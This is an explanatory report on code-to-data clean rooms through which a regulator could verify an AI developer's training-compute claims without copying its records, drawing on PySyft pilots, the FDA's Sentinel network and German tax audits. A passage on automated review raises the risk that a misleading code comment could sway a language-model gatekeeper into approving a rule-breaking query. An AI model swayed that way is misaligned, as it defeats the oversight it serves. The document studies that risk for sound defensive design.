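# Code-to-data clean rooms: how a regulator can query an AI developer's records without taking a copy

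## What a code-to-data clean room is and why a regulator would use one

A code-to-data clean room lets an outside party query data that its owner will not hand over. "Code-to-data" means that the outside party sends a program to where the data is kept, instead of the owner sending out the data. The clean room is the environment where the program runs. Only approved queries can run there, the outside party can neither see nor copy the data, and only approved results come out. Advertisers have worked this way since the late 2010s. A regulator could do the same with an AI developer's records of how it trained a model.

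The European Union's AI Act shows why a regulator might want a clean room. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations). Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps this threshold. The Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's guidelines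 on general-purpose AI models (European Commission, 2025).

When a developer declares that its model stayed under a regulatory limit, the proof is in the developer's records, which are full of trade secrets. If the regulator takes a copy, thieves have a second place to steal those secrets from, and the developer can't control how well the regulator guards the copy. Without a copy or another way to check the records, the regulator has to rely on the developer's declaration.

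### What the records contain

Training records are a developer's logs and inventories of how it made a model. Which of them matter depends on the arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, set out two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. The other is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it processes in training. The inputs sit in several kinds of record:

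- Job ledgers, with a line for each training job: how many accelerators it used, for how many hours, and for which model.
- Utilisation logs and cluster specifications, which give the type of chip, the number format and the speed achieved.
- Dataset inventories, covering what the model trained on, how many tokens that came to and which parts another model generated.
- Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters from points during training, and the specification of its architecture.

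Developers keep most of this information private. When Erben and colleagues wrote, several companies had released reasoning models, but only the Chinese company DeepSeek had published details about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

A regulator also cannot simply add up every hour in the ledger, because some compute does not count. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Evaluations and safety testing do not count, and neither does compute that contributes only through what people learn from it. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data, while noting that a recital of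 the Act suggests counting it. The same ledger can therefore give different totals under different definitions. Whoever checks the total has to know what each job was for, which a figure for total electricity or chip-hours would not show.

### From advertising to AI audits

The term "data clean room" comes from advertising. An advertiser knows who bought its product, a platform knows who saw the advertisement, and neither wants to give the other its customer list. Google's Ads Data Hub was an early product for this situation. By 2018, with the EU's data protection regulation in force, it was the only way to use Google's advertising data in Europe. In 2019 the Hershey Company proposed a clean room to retailers so that it could find out whether its advertisements led people to buy its chocolate, but the retailers resisted. In 2023 an industry body, IAB Tech Lab, published common principles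 for clean rooms. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a clean room does not by itself make data sharing private.

In remote data science, a more general form of the idea, a researcher writes a program, the owner of the data runs it, and the researcher receives the output. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* applied this to AI in 2023. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, an open-source library for this kind of work. In its design, the outside auditor first receives mock data, which is invented but has the same structure as the real data, and uses it to write the audit program. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two uses of OpenMined's tools. Outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithm of the video platform Dailymotion without seeing the underlying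 data, and the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran a trial evaluation in which a public model and a public dataset stood in for secret ones.

No regulator is known to have queried an AI developer's training records in this way. The incentives would also differ from those in an advertising clean room, where two companies sign a contract because both want the answer. A developer under investigation may prefer that the regulator get no answer, or a wrong one.

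### Four ways to check a claim

The easiest check is a signed statement, with a penalty for lying. Much of the EU regime currently works this way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including those about compute use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) had already warned that companies' self-reporting may be unreliable because their incentives to obfuscate are growing.

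A regulator can partly check a developer's statement without seeing any records. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both the hardware-based and the parameter-based estimates of compute, and treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on either side of it. The developer also supplies the inputs to both estimates, so it could make false figures agree, and Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison cannot detect fraud. Cloud companies are a partly independent source. Heim and colleagues argue that billing and usage data can show whether a customer ran a large training job and how much compute it took. This data does not show what a model trained on or whether a given evaluation took place, and many of the largest developers own their data centres or work closely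 with the company that does.

The regulator could instead demand a copy. This gives it the most freedom, since it can ask any question, repeat the analysis and notice things it had not thought to look for. The Commission can request information under the Act and must keep trade secrets confidential, but that duty only provides for punishment after a leak. OpenMined makes the same point about confidentiality agreements, that it is almost impossible to enforce what someone does with information once they have it. The signatories of the open letter say that AI systems attacked European IT systems in 2026, and storing copies of several developers' secrets on one authority's servers could expose them all to such an attack.

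A regulator could send an inspector to examine the records on site. OpenMined gives the example of the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where a researcher with special sworn status enters a secure building without any electronics, analyses sensitive data on a computer there and submits the code to a member of staff. The researcher leaves without the results, and if the project passes review, an employee runs the code and sends the output on. Only what the staff have checked leaves the building, but every question requires a trip and someone to host the visitor. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU's 2026 amendment gave inspection powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, as part of its supervision of certain AI systems, such as some that developers build on general-purpose models.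 It is less clear whether those powers would let an inspector examine a model's training ledger in person.

A query sent to the data keeps the last part of that procedure but doesn't require a building. The regulator writes its program using mock data and sends it to the developer, where someone accepts or refuses it. If the program is accepted, the regulator gets the output back. OpenMined contrasts this with an ordinary programming interface, or API, which lets outsiders ask only the questions its owner built it to answer. An API is efficient when many people ask the same thing, but a regulator following up an odd answer will want to ask something nobody planned for.

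One drawback of querying records is that the regulator gets back only what it asks for, whereas it could browse a copy. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could also reject any query, and it would make little sense to give that right to a company under investigation.

### Structured transparency

The general theory behind these arrangements comes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it follows rules, fixed beforehand, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot does this, and so does a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns whether a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents. The definition covers how to enforce a flow of information once people have agreed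 on it, not which rules are good.

Sharing information usually raises three problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can then do what they like with it. The bundling problem is that one fact often cannot be shared without others. For example, a driver's licence proves the holder's age only if the whole card is shown, including the address, because nobody would trust a date of birth cut out of it. Appointing a trusted overseer can avoid both problems, but it creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer now knows everything and someone has to watch the overseer. A regulator holding copies of every developer's training records would be such an overseer.

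Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five parts and illustrate them with a posted letter. Each has a counterpart in the clean room.

- Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it, as the postal service carries a sealed envelope. Here the regulator's program reads the ledger and the regulator does not.
- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the answer to other facts about the input. The letter-writer achieves it by leaving sensitive things out. A regulator that learns a model's total compute should not be able to deduce the developer's efficiency from it.
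- Input verification means that the recipient can check where the information came from, as with a signature. For a regulator the issue is whether the ledger is the real one.
- Output verification means that the recipient can check the processing, as an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody has altered the letter. The regulator needs to know that the developer ran the approved program and returned its actual result.
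- Flow governance concerns who can change the rules. Trask and colleagues compare it to a safe with a combination that only the recipient knows. In the clean room it covers who approves queries and who can block them.

Secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a computer that its operator cannot read, help with input privacy. Adding calibrated random noise to the results helps with output privacy.

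Of the five parts, output privacy (whether results leak) and input verification (whether the records are genuine) cause most of the difficulty when a regulator is the one asking. If the developer has falsified its ledger, even a clean room that leaks nothing will give the regulator a false total. If the ledger is accurate but whoever approves queries and results is careless, the regulator gets a true total along with details it should never have had. The two problems need separate fixes, because improving the noise added to results doesn't correct a false ledger, and better proof of the ledger's origin doesn't stop a leak.

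Progress on either privacy or verification can make the other harder. Trask and colleagues describe the two as being in tension. An inspector who may not look at individual entries, for example, will not notice that some of them look odd. Early deployments have focused heavily on privacy. In the Dailymotion deployment, researchers got an answer without seeing private data, but Beers and Toner list protection against an owner who deletes logs or swaps the audited model among the features that future set-ups could include.

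The signature in the letter example is also less useful to a regulator than to a friend. Trask and colleagues define input verification as checking that information comes from a source the recipient trusts, but a regulator's source is the company it is checking. A signed ledger proves that the developer produced it, which is useful later in court, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true. In their smart electricity meter example, Trask and colleagues say that verification is probably unnecessary because nobody involved has a reason to corrupt the data, whereas a developer just under a legal threshold does have a reason to corrupt its records.

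### A worked example

Take an invented developer that has trained one model. Its accelerators have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 chip in the 16-bit number format, and they run at 35% utilisation on average. One accelerator working for one hour therefore performs

10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600 = 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP.

The developer's job ledger has two runs in it, both of which contributed to the model and so both of which count.

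| Run | Accelerator-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 million | 6.30 × 10^24 |
| B | 1.4 million | 1.764 × 10^24 |
| Total | 6.4 million | 8.064 × 10^24 |

The total is about 81% of the EU threshold of 10^25. On these figures the model is not presumed to carry systemic risk, and the developer has no duty to notify the Commission on grounds of compute.

The regulator cannot check that from the hours alone, because the total also depends on how fully the chips were used. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for training language models between 20% and 60%. It falls short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. With the same 6.4 million hours, 20% utilisation gives 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 60% gives 1.38 × 10^25. The model crosses the threshold at a little over 43%. So the regulator's query has to read the utilisation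 logs as well as the ledger, and those logs would show a competitor how efficiently the developer runs its hardware.

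## How a regulator's query is written, approved and run

PySyft is a convenient system for following a query from start to finish because OpenMined has published tutorials for each stage. The tutorials describe a researcher and a data owner who want to work together. Here, the regulator takes the researcher's role and the AI developer takes the data owner's.

Take the invented developer again, with its two training runs, A and B. The regulator wants to recompute the model's training compute from the developer's own records. In pseudocode, with "M" for the model:

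```
function training_compute(jobs, usage, chips):
    total = 0
    for each job in jobs:
        if job.model is "M" and job.purpose is not "evaluation":
            peak  = chips[job.chip].peak_flop_per_second
            share = average of usage.utilisation for this job
            total = total + job.accelerator_hours × 3600 × peak × share
    return total
```

The program reads the job ledger, the utilisation log and a short table of chip speeds. It leaves out evaluation runs, which don't count towards the EU threshold.

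### Loading the records

The developer first launches a server, which can sit in its own cloud account, according to the UK government's case study of PySyft, *OpenMined*. It then loads a real and a mock version of each table onto the server. In OpenMined's 2023 tutorial, the mock table matches the real one in size, columns and data types. The developer also attaches a description and the name of someone who can answer questions, and lets the regulator open an account. Suppose the mock table is a ledger listing two runs of 1,000 accelerator-hours each, at 50% utilisation.

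A dishonest developer could load a false ledger at this point. OpenMined describes five set-ups of increasing cost and warns that the simplest requires the auditor to trust that the data is genuine. The most elaborate would make it very difficult to swap or fake the data, but the tutorial demonstrates only the simplest.

### Writing the query

The regulator logs in and sees a list of the tables. In *Part 3* of a later OpenMined tutorial, which uses a cancer dataset, the researcher can open the mock half of each table but has no permission to read the real half.

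The regulator then writes the query in ordinary Python, with a few restrictions. OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* requires each query to be self-contained, with every constant, helper function and library import inside it. This is a technical requirement, but it also means the reviewer doesn't have to look for code elsewhere. The query can return numbers, text, tables and a few other types. A chart must be returned as a binary file, which is much harder to check than a number.

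Before submitting a query, the regulator can test it on mock data using its own computer, a temporary server that imitates the developer's, or, if the developer allows it, the developer's actual server. With this data, the compute query should give 2 × 1,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which the regulator can confirm by hand.

### Submitting it with limits

The regulator submits the code together with limits on its use. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes two kinds of limit. An input policy fixes which data the code may run on, so code approved for one dataset cannot be run on another. An output policy fixes how many times the code may run and can restrict which parts of the result are returned.

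The software environment needs its own approval if the query uses a library that the server lacks. According to OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)*, the regulator can ask for a custom environment, and the owner accepts or refuses. In OpenMined's newer tool, Syft Client, each job includes a file listing the libraries it needs, and the file can name exact versions. Naming the exact version is useful because the same code can give different answers under different versions of a library.

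For the compute query the limits would be:

- Input: the job ledger, the utilisation log and the chip list, and no other data.
- Output: one run, returning only the total.
- Runtime: the server's standard Python environment.

These limits control where and how often the code runs, but not what its output reveals. A query permitted to run once on the ledger could return the whole ledger. OpenMined suggests that owners write their own stricter policies, for example to release only aggregated results or to enforce a privacy budget. PySyft does not include these by default, so someone still has to read the code.

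The regulator adds a short description of the query's purpose, and the request goes to the developer as "pending". If the regulator tries to run the code before approval, the server returns an error.

### Review, running and release

In OpenMined's *Part 4*, the owner checks that the code matches its description and looks for anything malicious. The owner runs the code on the mock data to check that the output matches the researcher's, and then on the real data. Approval comes after both runs, and only the owner or an administrator can approve or refuse. The owner can attach a reason to a refusal, and the server logs each change of status.

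The compute query would give the developer 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP on the mock data and 8.064 × 10^24 FLOP on the real data. The developer would check the real-data result for confidential details and approve the request, and the regulator would download the result. The output policy would then block a second run.

If the real data is on the machine that the regulator logs in to, the regulator can run the approved code itself. In the most secure arrangement, as OpenMined's *PySyft* explains, the real data is on a separate machine with no network connection, and an employee of the owner carries code and results between the two machines. The regulator can then only collect the output.

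This order of events suits a hospital lending data to a researcher better than it suits a company under investigation, because the developer sees the answer before the regulator does. In the 2023 tutorial, the owner runs the code by hand and deposits the result for the auditor, so a dishonest owner could deposit a different number.

### Three ways to approve code

At OpenMined's highest security setting, employees read every line of an outside program before it runs on private data. This gives the regulator the most freedom, since it can ask anything it can program. It also takes the most time, because the regulator must wait while the developer's staff review each request, and a correction means a new request and another wait. Ten lines of arithmetic are easy to check, but in a long program a tired reviewer might miss a line that hides run B's utilisation in the last digits of the total.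 Manual review also gives a reluctant developer a chance to object to or delay every query.

The developer could instead approve a template once and let the regulator fill in the blanks, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for many of its drug-safety queries. The compute query, for example, could have blanks for the model's name and a range of dates. Answers would come back almost at once, but only to questions that someone had foreseen. If the regulator can choose any dates, though, it can ask for the total up to March and then up to April, and subtract one from the other to get the figure for a single run. So the approval has to cover the permitted values as well as the code. A fixed template also shows the developer in advance which columns matter, which would help anyone who wanted to doctor them. Beers and Toner raise a similar concern about model evaluations, where a company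 that knows the test questions can train its model on them.

Signing code lets institutions share the work of reviewing it. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes this for federated learning, in which several institutions train one model while each keeps its data on site. Each institution therefore has to run code that somebody else wrote. If each one reviews the code itself, they duplicate work and reach inconsistent conclusions. If a single central body reviews it, that body becomes a bottleneck and everyone has to trust it. In the scheme that Kotevska and colleagues prefer, the code's authors and reviewers sign it digitally, a hub distributes it with the signatures, and each institution decides whose signatures to accept. Only its owner can make a digital signature, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the code.

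A regulator could publish the compute query for a national testing institute and a security firm to sign. Any developer that trusted both could let its server run the query without its own review. The regulator would keep most of its freedom, because reviewers can sign new code. One review would serve every developer, but a mistake in it would also affect them all. Reviewers who have seen only mock data can vouch that the code is safe, but not that it will give the right answer on a particular ledger. Kotevska and colleagues note that the field still lacks shared standards for signatures and trust rules, and they give no measurements of how well signed code works in practice.

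Automation could reduce the work of reading requests. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) sketches a gatekeeper that uses a language model to check each request against the owner's written rules, for example that no personal data may appear in the output. Before relying on such a gatekeeper, a developer would want to know how easily a misleading comment in the code could lead the model to approve a request that breaks the rules.

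A regulator would probably need more than one of these methods. A signed template suits the question about the compute threshold, which is the same for every developer and will come up repeatedly. Following up an odd answer takes new code, which a person will have to read.

### What mock data cannot show

Testing a query on mock data shows whether it runs, but not whether its answer will be right. In OpenMined's cancer tutorial, the researcher's program predicts diagnoses with 59% accuracy on the mock test data and 97% on the real test data. The 59% doesn't indicate how well the program works, because the mock values were made up.

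Wagh and colleagues, who ran the pilot on LinkedIn data, say they could not have run queries successfully without mock data, but they still had unforeseen problems when they moved to the real data. The mock dataset was smaller and cleaner, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, whereas the real values had long tails and many outliers. The researchers had to find this out by sending further requests and adjusting their analysis.

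The compute query has a flaw of the same kind. Suppose half the entries in the real utilisation log are for aborted starts, at 5% utilisation, and half are for full-length stretches of training, at 35%. The aborted starts took up hardly any chip time, so the true total is still about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. But the query takes a plain average of the entries, 20%, and returns 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It should have weighted each entry by its hours. In the mock log every entry was 50%, so both methods gave the same answer and the test could not reveal the mistake.

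Other differences between mock and real records can do similar damage:

- Missing fields: if run B has no utilisation entry, and the software skips blanks when it adds up, the query returns 6.30 × 10^24 without any error message.
- Unexpected values: the developer may have logged run B under a code name instead of "M". The query skips it and again returns 6.30 × 10^24.
- Different units: run B's cluster may record hours per machine, with eight chips in each machine. The ledger then shows 175,000 hours instead of 1.4 million, and the total comes to 6.52 × 10^24.
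- Odd formats: if the log for run B has 35 where the query expects 0.35, the total comes to 1.83 × 10^26, about 18 times the threshold.

An error as large as the last one is easy to notice. The others give plausible totals that are about a fifth too low. That doesn't matter for this developer, which is under the threshold anyway, but the same errors could make a developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 appear to be under it. A query that crashes is less harmful, since it requires only another round of approval.

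A cautious regulator would have the query return diagnostics with the total, such as the number of jobs counted, jobs skipped and blanks found. The regulator could also start with a query that only describes the data. According to the UK government's case study, one of the four researchers in the pilots did this, producing descriptive statistics for the others to build on. But descriptive statistics can reveal a lot about training records. If a ledger covers only two runs, the smallest and largest utilisation figures are the figures for those runs.

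More realistic mock data has the same drawback. Wagh and colleagues list a few real samples, synthetic records or old snapshots as possible sources. A few real rows out of 70 million reveal very little, but one real row from a two-run ledger is half of the ledger. So the developer would have to invent messy records, with blanks, aborted starts and mixed units. A developer that would prefer the query to fail has no reason to do this work. If the regulator could prescribe the ledger's format, it could write its own mock data and depend much less on the developer.

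### The Christchurch Call pilots

OpenMined has tested this workflow on real company data. The test grew out of the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations formed to tackle extremist content online after a terrorist streamed his 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a joint project to study recommendation algorithms, with OpenMined developing the software. In its first phase, which ended in November 2023, four outside researchers queried data at Dailymotion and LinkedIn.

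Dailymotion loaded 10 million records of video recommendations. The records linked each video's title and tags to how heavily the platform's algorithms recommended it, and to an internal "suggestiveness" score that combined signals of violence and sexual content. The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithms disproportionately boosted suggestive videos. They submitted code and an explanation of their method, and Dailymotion's data governance team read every query before it ran.

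According to Beers and Toner, the researchers found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues report that the main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores, while two others recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. They take this as a sign that Dailymotion deliberately kept suggestive content out of those two, perhaps to protect advertisers' brands or to comply with regulations. That is plausible, but records of recommendations can't confirm a motive. The researchers also had to accept Dailymotion's own score as the measure of suggestiveness.

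Dailymotion could approve or refuse everything, from the topic to each piece of code. Beers and Toner say that the set-up avoided a long legal review, which made the work much easier for both sides. Wagh and colleagues do not report how long Dailymotion's reviews took or whether it refused any queries, so the pilot provides little evidence of how manual approval would handle a steady flow of questions.

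LinkedIn took a more automated approach. According to OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, LinkedIn made about 70 million rows available, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise so that a result barely depends on any single record. LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query, and PySyft enforced it. One analysis found that technology, finance and law were over-represented in the data by a factor of two to three compared with US employment figures.

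The researchers also compared how evenly the two platforms spread attention. On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations, while the top 10% on LinkedIn received about 25%. The comparison is loose because LinkedIn's data covered only the top post in each session, though OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* presents it as a finding about the algorithms.

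The published accounts disagree about how the pilots protected the data. The UK case study describes all the queries as differentially private, with an automatic budget. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, though they call one Dailymotion calculation, a measure of inequality, differentially private. Their account is more specific and probably more reliable, but it isn't independent. Most of its authors work for OpenMined, including all four people who wrote the Christchurch Call's technical report on the pilots.

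The Twitter pilot is much less well documented. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* describes a plan to give outsiders access to non-public Twitter data but contains no results. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter similar to Dailymotion's. The UK case study lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as places where OpenMined deployed the software.

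### PySyft and NIST since the pilots

The UK case study also warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. OpenMined has since named further users and partners, including Reddit's programme for outside researchers and the national statistics offices of the United States, Canada and Italy.

By 2026 OpenMined was also offering a lighter tool. PyPI's *Syft-client* describes how the researcher and the owner exchange code and results through storage they already use, such as Google Drive, so nobody has to set up a server. The division between mock and private data is the same. The owner approves each collaborator and then each job, which runs in an isolated environment on the owner's machine. A related product for federated learning, OpenMined's *syft-flwr*, keeps an audit log of approvals that nobody can alter. OpenMined still labels its serverless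 mode "alpha", an early test version. An AI developer may not want queries about its training runs to pass through ordinary cloud storage, so the server version looks more suitable for a regulator.

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST announced it in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The agreement covers evaluations, as do OpenMined's two pilots with secure enclaves, which it describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024) and *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,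 frontier-class AI model* (2026).

Training records have received less attention. In 2023 OpenMined named training data and compute allocation as subjects for later tutorials, but the projects it has publicised since are mostly about evaluations, official statistics and federated learning.

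## Regulators that already query records they do not hold

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Sentinel System is a much more mature code-to-data system than the PySyft pilots. Since 2016 it has supported drug safety decisions by querying health records that stay with insurers and health systems. The EU has a similar network, DARWIN EU, which has been complete since 2023 and supports the European Medicines Agency, according to *A Regulatory Perspective on a UK Federated Data Network*.

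Sentinel originated in a 2007 law that required the FDA to look actively for risks in drugs already on the market. Clinical trials are often too small to reveal a drug's rare side effects, but insurers have billing records for millions of people who took it.

### How a Sentinel query travels

The Sentinel Operations Center, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, sits between the FDA and the organisations that hold the data. Sentinel Initiative lists 13 of these "data partners", including the insurers Aetna and Humana, several regional branches of the health system Kaiser Permanente, and two universities that hold data from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. A study goes through five steps:

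1. The FDA sends a study design to the operations centre.
2. The centre turns the design into a program and sends it to the partners with relevant data.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own data, behind its own firewall.
4. Each partner chooses whether to return the result, as Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security* explains.
5. The centre combines the results and reports to the FDA.

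The results are usually summaries, such as counts, and the program has to return the right ones. Suppose one insurer finds 40 serious bleeds in 5,000 patient-years of treatment and another finds 30 in 2,500. The centre adds these to get 70 bleeds in 7,500 patient-years, or 9.3 per 1,000. If the insurers had returned only their rates, 8 and 12 per 1,000, the centre might have averaged them to get 10, which gives too much weight to the smaller insurer.

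By October 2025 the network covered 541.5 million patient identifiers and 1.5 billion person-years of data (Sentinel Initiative, 2025), up from 500.1 million and 1.3 billion in April 2024 (Sentinel Initiative, *Key Database Statistics*, 2024). Both identifier counts exceed the US population because they go back to 2000 and a person who changes insurer can be counted twice. The 138.7 million members currently adding new data are a better guide to how many people a new study could follow.

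Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) lists 86 studies between 2022 and 2024. They contributed to four changes to drug labels and one product withdrawal, and in 17 studies the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. By law, the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk after approval only if it finds that Sentinel's core system and reports of side effects will not be sufficient.

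### One format for every holder

Each insurer has its own database, and a program written for one would fail on another. Sentinel solves this with a common data model, a fixed set of tables and columns that every partner uses. A partner extracts records from its billing or medical systems, converts them to the common format, removes or masks direct identifiers, and keeps the converted copy on its own site.

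The operations centre can then write a program once and run it at every partner. It also has general-purpose programs, similar to the templates in the previous section, with blanks for the drug, the outcome and the dates. Some count how many people use a drug, some compare two drugs, and others repeat a comparison as new data arrives. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* says the common format lets the FDA run studies quickly because it doesn't need new programs for each one. Without the format, someone would have to write, test and review a separate program for each holder every time a new question came up.

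Sentinel's common data model takes work to maintain. Sentinel added tables for drugs given in hospital in 2016, links between mothers and their infants in 2018, and information extracted from doctors' notes in 2023. Its tools also depend on SAS, a commercial statistics package. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* (Finster, Wenzel and Taghizadeh, 2025) scored four common data models on criteria such as how widely they are used and how many kinds of data they suit. Sentinel's came last, though it was built for drug safety, not general use.

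### Checking the data

Every time a partner loads new data, the operations centre sends it a quality-checking program that tests more than 900 parameters. The partner runs the program, explains any problems and returns a report. Staff at the centre then compare the new data with the previous load and send questions, which the partner has to answer before the centre approves the data for use.

An AI regulator could apply the same three levels of checks to training records, and they would catch several of the errors that spoiled the invented compute query in the previous section.

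| Level | What Sentinel checks | What it could catch in training records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether any tables, columns or values are missing | Run B has no utilisation entry |
| 2 | Whether the tables agree with one another | The ledger gives run B 175,000 hours, but the utilisation log covers 1.4 million |
| 3 | Whether the data is consistent with the previous load | March's total is lower than it was in the last load |

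A lower total for March might be an honest correction, so the third check only tells the regulator what to ask about.

### A study of blood thinners

*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) used Sentinel to compare three blood thinners taken to prevent strokes caused by an irregular heartbeat. Earlier research had found that one of them, rivaroxaban, had a worse balance of benefits and harms in people aged 65 or over, but it was unclear whether the same was true of younger patients.

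Four national insurers and one state Medicaid programme took part as data partners. The study covered more than 173,000 patients aged 21 to 64 who started one of the drugs between October 2010 and February 2022. Patients needed at least six months of earlier insurance records so that the program could identify their other illnesses and medicines. The analysis weighted the patients to make the groups similar, and followed them until they had a bleed or a stroke, stopped or switched the drug, or no longer appeared in the data.

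Patients on rivaroxaban had major bleeding outside the skull at nearly twice the rate of those on apixaban (hazard ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.56 to 2.34). The two groups had about the same risk of stroke.

The study also ran into a limit of reusable programs. Sentinel's standard tools could not fit one statistical model to all three drugs, so Bradley and colleagues ran three comparisons of two drugs each. To check whether this mattered, they used the same method to repeat an earlier Medicare study that had used a single model, and the findings did not change materially. A regulator that adapts its question to a standard tool would be wise to run a similar test.

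### When Sentinel sends person-level data

Partners send summaries by default but sometimes send records about individuals. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* gives the example of a question about people who received specific vaccines on specific dates. The partner removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers, and only authorised people at the operations centre, or working on its behalf, can see the records. The FDA typically receives summaries, usually without the partners' names.

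Some questions need more detail than the common format contains. Billing records show which drugs a patient collected, but they often omit details such as whether the patient smokes. According to a Sentinel System (2024) presentation, the FDA judged the core system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, and a key reason was the lack of clinical detail.

Sentinel's Innovation Center, which develops new methods, has therefore built a second network that links billing data to electronic health records for more than 20 million people. It chose partners partly for their ability to share raw data with the center under data use agreements. So even a well-established query system sometimes has to rely on data sharing. An AI regulator could have the same difficulty if a ledger shows how long a job ran but not what it was for.

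### Why Sentinel's holders have little reason to lie

Sentinel differs from AI oversight in an important way because the organisations holding its data are not the ones under scrutiny. None of its data partners is a drug maker. An insurer gains little by hiding bleeds caused by another company's drug, and may well be paying to treat them. An AI developer's training records, by contrast, are evidence about the developer itself.

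Sentinel's partners can decline to return a result because the FDA can usually carry on with the others, whereas an AI developer that declined would leave the regulator with no answer. Partners also run the quality checks themselves, which is a sensible way to find mistakes but offers less protection against dishonesty. A dishonest holder could alter its records consistently before running the checks and still pass the first two levels. The third level would catch the change only if the new figures conflicted with an earlier data load.

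Sentinel also publishes its programs, and posted 39 analysis packages between 2022 and 2024 so that other researchers could repeat its work. For an AI regulator, publishing its programs would carry the same risk as using a fixed template.

### German tax audits

In a German tax audit, the records do belong to the party under scrutiny. Section 147(6) of Germany's Fiscal Code lets the tax office examine a business's electronic records, and the federal finance ministry explains how in a set of rules known by the abbreviation GoBD. Bundesministerium der Finanzen (2019) describes three kinds of access:

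- Direct access: the auditor reads, filters and sorts the data using the taxpayer's own hardware and software. The auditor cannot change anything or connect remotely.
- Indirect access: the taxpayer, or a contractor, analyses the data according to the auditor's instructions, and the auditor then reads the result.
- A copy: the taxpayer hands over the data in machine-readable form, together with whatever the auditor needs to interpret it. The tax office may not download the data itself.

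The tax office decides which of the three kinds of access to use and can combine them, as long as its demands are proportionate. Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen* (2024) now lets taxpayers supply the copy through an online exchange platform and expressly limits all three kinds of access to the scope of the audit. The tax office must delete its copy by the time the resulting tax assessments are final. A further amendment in July 2025 mostly concerned electronic invoices, according to Pagero's *BMF publishes second amendment to the GoBD*.

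Indirect access is the closest to a regulator's query in a clean room, but the auditor can demand only analyses that the taxpayer's system can already perform, and so cannot bring a new program. The auditor may also see the records, which a clean room is meant to prevent.

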